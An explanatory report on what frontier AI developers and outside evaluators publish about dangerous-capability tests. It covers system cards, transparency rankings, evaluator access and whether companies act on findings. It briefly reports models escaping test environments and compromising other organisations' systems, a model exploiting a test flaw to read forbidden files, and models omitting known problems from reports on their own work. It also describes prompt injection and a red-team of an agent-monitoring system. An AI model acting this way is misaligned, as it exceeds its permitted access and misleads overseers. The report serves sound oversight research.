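# Public data on frontier AI evaluations: what is published, what is withheld, and how it shapes the shared view of threats

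## What is a frontier AI evaluation, and what can be made public about it?

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what a frontier model can do or how it behaves. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when released; in late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Their developers test them, and so do outside firms, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Much of this testing is for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities, such as hacking or working with pathogens, that could help someone cause severe harm. The results help developers decide whether and how to release a model. Some results are published, most often in a system card, which is the developer's report on a model and its tests.

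Testers have not settled on how to do any of this. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

### From a threat model to a decision

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. Testers usually develop this with specialists, drawing on past cases and on guesses about what future models will do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among the large developers in this industry body. If the threat is a criminal with little training breaking into a company's network, the specialists would ask which step stops such people today. It may be finding a flaw in the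 software, or moving from one machine to the next without setting off an alarm. The testers then write tasks that stand in for that step, since they cannot let a model attack a real company.

Evaluators then try to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time, a step called elicitation. Models with safety training often refuse to help with an attack, and a refusal looks the same as a failure in the scores. Some developers therefore keep a version with weaker restrictions just for testing, because they reason that a motivated attacker would get around the restrictions anyway.

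The effort put into testing a model can greatly change the result. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. After a project named Naptime gave it better tools, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*).

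A program, a person or another AI model scores the answers. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim writes that it depends whether a score of 90% is excellent or merely good. So testers often look for a baseline to compare the score with, for instance by giving the same tasks to people. That baseline depends on which people are chosen, how much time they get and whether they may search the web.

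Finally, the testers compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict the model. This step requires judgment, and the Frontier Model Forum says that one of the hardest parts of the work is deciding what score shows that a model really lowers the barriers to harm. Designated decision-makers, whom some developers keep separate from the testers, then decide whether to release the model or continue training it. Automated tests take days, while a closer study of one worrying skill can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look bad.

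Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score proves very little. A success shows that the model has the ability, so every result is a lower bound, and there is no principled way to tell whether someone else could get more out of the same model. Developers still treat low scores as evidence of safety. If novices using the model stay well below expert level on a key task, the Frontier Model Forum accepts this as a sign that the task is still an obstacle for attackers. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Barnett and Thiergart grant that for misuse by people, testers need only get more out of the model than the likely attackers would, though they doubt that testers currently do.

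### The main kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set, which works like a written exam. One item in bAbI, an old test of simple deduction, lists which animals fear which, including that wolves fear mice. It then says that Emily is a wolf and asks what she is afraid of. A computer can mark thousands of such answers quickly, but answering exam questions is far removed from causing harm in the real world.

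In an agent task, the model has to reach a goal over many steps. In τ-Bench Airline, for example, the model acts as a customer-service agent who talks with a simulated passenger, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow the airline's policy.

In expert red-teaming, people who know a field attack the system to find its weak points. In a harmless case, a call-centre veteran might try to talk the airline agent into a refund that the policy forbids. τ-Bench includes an automated version, a set of tasks in which the simulated passenger keeps pushing for an exception. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 13 of these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy under pressure about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had roughly the same overall score.

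An uplift study measures how access to AI affects people's performance. Researchers assign access at random and compare how well people do with and without it. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" differently, to mean the gain from one model version to the next.) METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, ran such a study on programmers working on their own open-source projects, randomly assigning whether they could use AI for each task. In early 2025, AI made them 19% slower (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a second round, which began that August, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less.

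METR does not trust the later figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the study probably missed the work where AI helps most. Uplift studies give some of the most direct evidence about risk, but they are slow, expensive and, as this one shows, easily distorted.

### What a tester can disclose

Suppose a developer reports only that its new model "solved 60% of cyber tasks". This invented example shows what each further disclosure would add.

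The least a developer can make public is that it ran a test. A reader of the 60% line learns that somebody tested for hacking, and can ask whether anybody tested for pathogens. Disclosing this does the developer little harm beyond inviting awkward questions, and without it outsiders have no basis for asking about the test. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this themselves, and nobody outside had a way to discover it.

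The headline result, the invented 60%, supports one modest inference, that the model would do about as well on more tasks drawn from the same pool. It comes with no level of difficulty and no earlier result for comparison. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave both when it reported that the models of 2025 scored 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Newer models have since passed 50%. If the invented 60% is published without such context, people will probably misread it. Developers test different things, and even on a test with the same name they may use different versions, tools or settings, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found when they tried to compare models in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. A reader who sets the 60% beside a rival's 50% may therefore be comparing results from different tests.

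Readers can answer many of their next questions from the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what a report on chemical and biological tests should state, and most of it also applies to hacking tests. The checklist includes the number of tasks and runs, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation, the human baseline, and the result that would have counted as dangerous.

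Suppose the developer now adds that it set 40 tasks and gave the model ten attempts at each. That makes 400 attempts, of which 240 succeeded. This scale is realistic, since *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with ten runs and 400 samples in all. Two very different models fit the developer's description. A steady model could solve 24 of the tasks every time and the other 16 never, while an erratic model could solve each of the 40 tasks six times out of ten.

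The erratic model is more useful to an attacker who can retry. If the developer counts a task as solved when any attempt works, the steady model scores 60% and the erratic one 100%. Kirgis and colleagues use a stricter measure for τ-Bench, the chance that five attempts all succeed. The steady model still scores 60% on that measure, but the erratic one scores about 2%, because it succeeds on six of ten attempts at each task, and only 6 of the 252 ways to pick five of those ten attempts include no failures.

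The reader would also learn from the method whether the developer tested the version on sale or one with fewer refusals, and whose results it used for comparison. Professionals given a day might have solved 75%, for example. If the developer had set 80% as its danger threshold beforehand, a score of 60% is mildly reassuring. If it had set no threshold, outsiders can't tell whether any score would have changed its plans. Writing all this up takes time during a rushed release, and some details of elicitation are trade secrets or could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show sensitive details to an independent body and print its statement in the report.

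Item-level results, the outcomes of each separate task, show which tasks the model solved and whether it is the steady or the erratic one. If the 24 successes are all beginners' exercises and the 16 failures are all long break-ins, 60% overstates the danger.

Item-level data can reveal that a test measures something other than what its name suggests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,000 bAbI items like the one about Emily. The items fell into three clusters according to the animal in the correct answer, which suggests that the scores partly reflect a model's leaning towards "wolf" or "sheep" rather than its skill at deduction. Outsiders can also use released data to study questions that the original researchers did not ask. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's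 released data on programmers to estimate a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall.

The usual objection to releasing such data is that test material gets into the training data of later models and inflates their scores (contamination). Formatting and checking the data also takes work, but this is a smaller objection because the evaluation has already produced the answers.

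Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, show how it got its results. In the invented case, they might reveal that the model found the answers to 4 of its 24 solved tasks on a website, and that 6 of its 16 failures came from a broken test machine. Without those ten tasks, its score would be 20 out of 30, or 67%. Real corrections can be much larger. When Kirgis and colleagues read the transcripts of τ-Bench Airline, they found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original average had made the models look about half as reliable as they were. Transcripts are also among the more sensitive things to release because they can expose private data, trade secrets and test content, so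 the same researchers recommend redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators.

Finally, an evaluator can publish the tasks themselves. Outsiders can then repeat the test on another model, give it to a different group of people, or improve the elicitation and see whether a score of 60% rises to 90%. Engineers at Google found the jump from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2 because Meta had published the test and they could run it themselves. But publishing the tasks can spoil a test for later use, and tasks about weapons may be dangerous to read. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results and methods for 17 tests but keeps the tasks private. NIST has also begun a programme that tests models on data hidden from them in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

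### What "shared understanding" means

One aim of UK AISI's report is "a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". This phrase is more useful if it means that people with different access and interests can see the same evidence and identify where they disagree, rather than that they all hold the same opinion.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to "read our reports and form their own views", partly because they stand to lose from a catastrophe and gain much less than company staff do from moving fast. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator is not lying. There are also practical limits to what evaluators can publish. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had compromised the platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

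A hospital's head of security might find the 60% alarming while an engineer at the developer is unconcerned. With only that number, they can compare impressions but not find the source of their disagreement. The method, item-level results and transcripts might let them agree that the model solved 20 of 30 valid tasks and that professionals did somewhat better. They would still disagree about whether a practice network with nobody defending it resembles a hospital's network, but that is a disagreement about the threat model, and somebody could design a test for it.

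## What do AI developers publish about their own tests?

Developers put most of what they disclose into system cards, and by the autumn of 2026 some of these were as long as books. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists contents up to page 210. (The two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser ones, to vetted people and organisations.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches its main assessment of dangerous capabilities on page 71, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) continues past page 92.

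All three companies released newer models within weeks. Google announced its next model on October 28 in the post *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 on November 17. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card as it appears, covered Anthropic's new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

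Besides METR and UK AISI, the outside groups that contributed tests include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came out on December 2, fifteen days after the model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (2026) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1); Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 9) | GPT-6 Astra (September 3); GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 17) | Gemini 4 Argon (limited rollout by October 1) |
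| Length | At least 210 pages for 5.1 | More than 70 pages for GPT-6 Astra | More than 90 pages |
| Main risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour, misuse of agents | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement, misaligned behaviour, resistance to monitoring | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
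| A central judgment | Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one | GPT-6.2 reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking and "High" for biology and chemistry | AI does not yet greatly speed up AI research from end to end |
| Outside tests | METR, UK AISI | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, SecureBio | Sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation |
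| When the report appeared | Release day for 5.1; within two days for 5.2 | Release day for both | During October |

The page counts overstate how much a reader learns about catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has 16 pages on chemical and biological tests and 14 on hacking, compared with 27 on the model's possible welfare and 40 on general abilities such as coding and legal work. Google devotes 7 pages to hacking and 15 to manipulation, although it first offered Argon to selected cyber defenders and partners, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026).

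The cards have still grown quickly. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), in July 2025 a non-profit counted 122 pages in Anthropic's joint card for its Opus and Sonnet models of the time. Two of those pages covered outside evaluations. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 had at least 210 pages.

Developers publish many of their results as numbers, but it is not always clear what number would have counted as a bad result. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had teams attempt research tasks with the model's help, including one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). On that task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus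 5.5. But no submission has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 remained below its threshold for helping to create new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company should make clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

OpenAI publishes figures on GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. In one set of automated attacks, the share the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about one attack in 480 now works, compared with one in 27 before.

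OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to the card. It removed a chart comparing models because it caused confusion, and two weeks later, on September 22, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in old cards, since its graders, data and policies change. Readers who want to know whether the models have become safer over a year therefore depend on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to rerun.

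Meta has moved towards the same kind of reporting. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* groups the company's safety report for Muse Spark, a predecessor of its current models, with recent documents that state thresholds and outside evaluations much more explicitly than reports from the GPT-4 era did. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI sorts its main risks into malicious use and loss of control. A month later, in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it reported tests of how easily people could abuse the model, of worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and of knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. xAI ran these tests on a near-final version, whereas Anthropic tests the final version unless it states otherwise.

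The best comparison for the Chinese developers comes from two projects that track disclosure across companies, but their results from late 2025 predate every model in the table.

### What the transparency rankings measure

The broader of the two is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and business. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

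Much of the fall in the average score comes from a change in which companies took part, rather than from companies becoming less open. On the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies new that year have 86 points between them: DeepSeek has 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The unrounded average across all 13 companies is 40.69, or 529 points in total, so the nine that also took part in 2024 averaged about 49. By this arithmetic, the newcomers explain roughly half of the drop.

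The other half is harder to divide among its causes. Five companies from 2024 left the index. The researchers also rewrote the indicators for the first time, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and requiring more detail for a point.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves when approached also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024, companies often used these reports to reveal things they had never published, which raised that year's scores. In 2025, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

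Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, with OpenAI down 14 points, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. Google and Anthropic lost only 6 and 5 points, drops small enough that stricter questions might explain them.

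AI developers are more open about evaluations than about most other topics. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose that they tested for capabilities and risks, and what the results were. They disclose much less about their methods, usually too little for anyone to repeat the test, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not judge whether contamination had affected the results.

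A company's total score doesn't reliably show how much it publishes about dangerous capabilities. A third of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and IBM's 95 reflects openness about the whole supply chain. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same middle group as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They suspect that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

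The Future of Life Institute's indicator is narrower and therefore more useful here. The November 2025 edition covers eight developers, three of them Chinese (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), and sets out which dangerous capabilities each tested for and how. For instance, it recorded that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version it released and tested for biological but not chemical risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card narrows that gap by including results from human-run tests for both.

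A companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), shows differences between developers that a yes-or-no answer about outside testing would hide. Google paid its outside testers for their time and let them choose their own methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. xAI did not mention outside testing in its published material. It told the institute in a survey that it had commissioned some, but gave no further details.

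### Promises and late reports

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. The next spring it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, as Fortune (2025) reported. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a model card a week later.

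Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16. By then the public had had access to the model for at least two weeks without any of the promised safety information. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the card was meagre and worrisome. In the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. In effect, Google treated a model labelled "preview" as not yet fully released, though people were already using it.

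Google did publish the fuller report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute based its account of Google's outside testing partly on it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) notes that it gives more information than earlier cards. Google also published a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which explains how the company builds its threat models and admits that its estimates of possible harm are highly uncertain. Google DeepMind now uses the cards for summaries and directs readers to such reports for its full results. The Argon report, at over 90 pages, continues that practice.

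That same spring, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Exempting models this way is a bigger loophole than a delay, because the developer decides which of its models count as frontier. A model behind the frontier may also have weaker safeguards, or reach far more people, than the one the company reports on.

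OpenAI has done better in 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it warned about the model's hacking ability and promised to publish details of its tests at launch, which it did. Later that month it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

Developers can also report a score on time but incompletely. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account, describes complaints in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group found that the model had not changed, but that a safety filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model. In September Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. In a footnote, it attributed a 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, to the cyber safeguards. Customers could now see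 how much the safeguards lowered scores on tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Models used only inside companies

Developers usually put a new model to work internally before they sell it, and may keep some models for their own use. Their staff use these models for real work, including writing code for the next models. Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may not get one.

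Anthropic has partly filled this gap. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, has a section on unreleased models and another on the review a model goes through before staff can use it. The report covers "Mythos 5 and Model 2", where "Model 2" is apparently a placeholder for a model without a public name. It also describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models.

It claims that misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the developer intended) is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside Anthropic. If so, this risk is greater in the setting the public sees least.

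The GPT-6 Astra card describes OpenAI's internal safeguards. After its models compromised Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI tightened the controls on training and evaluation. When it later realised that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, it encrypted copies of the model and monitored every task in which the model used tools, with alerts to people who could stop the work. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. These details are informative, but OpenAI published them on release day, after the period of purely internal use had ended.

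In the card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that reaches its High level for AI self-improvement, which roughly means the ability to speed up AI research. This wording leaves open whether an earlier internal model had already reached that level.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very capable at AI research. In these reviews, staff must explain in detail how they have reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google has committed to carrying out the reviews but not to publishing them, so outsiders can see only what it chooses to release.

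One of the few outside numbers comes from METR, which estimated shortly before the release of Fable 5.2 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had taken a different view in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's own measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. METR's central estimate is just under a doubling, and its upper estimate is well over. Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to argue that Anthropic should have declared Mythos 5.2 over its threshold for automated research. He could make that argument only because someone had published an estimate of the speedup inside the company.

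### Two readings of the record

Anthropic had published its 122-page card by July 2025, before California passed its transparency law for frontier AI, and the cards have since become longer and more regular. Laws now require some reporting, and Anthropic refers to the Californian and European rules in its cards, but much of the detail still seems to go beyond what a company would produce to satisfy a regulator.

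The cards also include many unflattering findings that a company would have left out if it only wanted to reassure people. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents. It reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It also admitted that the GPT-6.2 models had at first become easier to trick into harmful answers and were more likely to leave known problems out of reports on their own work.

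One reason to be skeptical of system cards is that the company that writes them also picks the tests, sets the level that counts as dangerous, decides whether the model has reached it, and makes money from the model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. Mowshowitz thinks its threshold decisions are usually good, but he describes them as "a function of vibes": the numbers go up with each model, and the company then decides whether they have gone up enough.

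Even a developer's sensible choices can leave outsiders with less information. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models were scoring close to the maximum. That is a good reason to stop using a test, but it means readers can no longer follow the results from one model to the next. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, found that most companies reported tests of a model either before adding safeguards or after, but not both. Readers need the first to know what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and the second to know whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's use of two names for one model helps with this, since it can test Mythos for raw ability and Fable for what the public gets, and it states which one it used each time.

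The admissions are good evidence that the cards are more than advertising, but much weaker evidence that they are complete, because readers who don't know which tests a company ran can't tell when one is missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusual because the whole card was missing, which any journalist could see. Fortune would have had nothing to report if Google had published a card on time but left out one bad result.

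How much one company discloses can also change a lot over time. Google made its promise in Seoul in 2024, broke it in the spring of 2025, and was publishing long safety reports by late 2026. Press criticism, competition with Anthropic and OpenAI, and new laws could each have contributed, but the public record does not show which mattered most. That makes it hard to predict what Google would publish if these pressures eased.

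## What do outside evaluators publish, and what happens to their findings?

Outside evaluators can fill some of the gaps in system cards by running tests the developer skipped and reporting results it would rather leave out. They still do a minority of the published work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to who ran it and who paid for it. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and the same few outside groups appear in different companies' cards.

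Like Apollo Research and SecureBio, the other groups tend to specialise. METR studies what models can do on their own and how a developer might lose control of them, while Pattern Labs studies hacking ability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave such groups early snapshots of its o3 model and the versions it was about to launch.

Epoch AI, a research group, mostly runs benchmarks of general ability on models already on sale. Many university groups also work with released models. Outsiders cover some subjects that developers neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and, in some areas, declining.

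Outside groups can test a public model and publish their findings without anyone's permission, but they start after release and have to work through the safeguards. Early access lets them find problems while there is still time to fix them, but only on terms the developer accepts. METR does both kinds of testing. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past reports and marks those done in partnership with a developer, such as the one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

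The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, describes outside testing in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) mainly as a way to confirm a company's evaluations or safety claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it similarly but adds that outsiders protect against blind spots. Evaluators who only check a company's claims will not examine subjects the company has left out.

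### How limited access misleads evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives evaluators all the internals and lets them retrain the model. Information about the model includes its training data, its safeguards and the developer's own test results. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days for testing, and others get none before release. In 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

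The same researchers combine model access and information into three levels and suggest when each might be enough:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

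Evaluators with limited access can miss a real danger. If they can use only the public version of a model, they may get refusals where the developer's own testers, using a less restricted version, would get answers. Query limits, which a patient attacker may not face, also matter. If a model completes a dangerous task on one attempt in 50, an evaluator limited to 20 attempts has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no success. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%.

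Limited access can also produce false alarms. Evaluators with no time to read the transcripts may conclude that a model is skilled at hacking when it only looked up the answers. Those who test a version without safeguards may overstate the danger of the released product if they don't know which safeguards it will have. Many early evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Time has become more important with the move to agent tasks, which have many steps at which the test itself can break.

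Developers have some reason to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version that never refuses requests to help carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and point to safeguards such as interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without holding a copy of it. They concede that some of the more secure tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

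### Who decides what becomes public

In 2026 some evaluators began working inside the companies. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is direct evidence that deeper access reveals problems that outsiders would otherwise miss.

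In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly promised employee-like access. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

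Both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

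The companies' replies partly confirm the story. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. This gives Anthropic a veto over new firms' reports as it expands the programme. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential material and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

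Some facts, such as how a company monitors its agents, can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging risk, so a rule that developers may redact only trade secrets would not settle what gets published. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The alternatives they list are a summary, a statement only that a review took place, and no disclosure.

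More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for similar conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their conditions include a time limit on redaction and freedom to disclose the terms of the evaluation. Disclosing those terms would let readers see whether the developer had a veto.

Developers also worry about legal risk. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that invites evaluators in may create records that others can use against it, a risk that a rival avoids by refusing. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, could reassure companies. But the public might then see only the reviews that went well.

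### What companies do with the findings

Publishing a finding does not oblige anyone to act on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that companies had acted on evaluators' findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

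Most of these findings do not call for a response from a particular company, so the researchers kept only those that were adverse, rested on empirical results, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, or 19%. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

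The researchers then searched for a company response to each of the 179 findings. A response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. For 154 findings, or 86%, they found nothing that qualified. They found some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case.

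The companies can't easily dismiss the list because it uses the developers' own frameworks as its standard. Those frameworks seldom treat bias or privacy as catastrophic risks, so the list probably leaves out many findings on them. The excluded findings were therefore not necessarily reassuring.

The 86% may overstate the share of dangers that companies ignored, because a company counts as having made no response if it fixes a flaw quietly or announces a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who showed the need for it. Companies can have ordinary reasons for both. Describing a fix may help attackers decide what to try next, and engineers may fold dozens of changes into the next model without recording which report prompted which change. If a company fixed a weakness in its internal monitoring, like those METR found at Anthropic, outsiders would have no way to see the repair.

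The true share of findings that led to action could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if companies made no private fixes, to 100%. Companies would have acted on just over half of the 179 findings if they had made 65 fixes without a public, attributed record. That is possible over three and a half years, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

The definition could also overstate how many flaws were fixed. It requires only that a company documented a mitigation, not that the mitigation worked, so some of the 25 findings with a response may describe flaws that persist.

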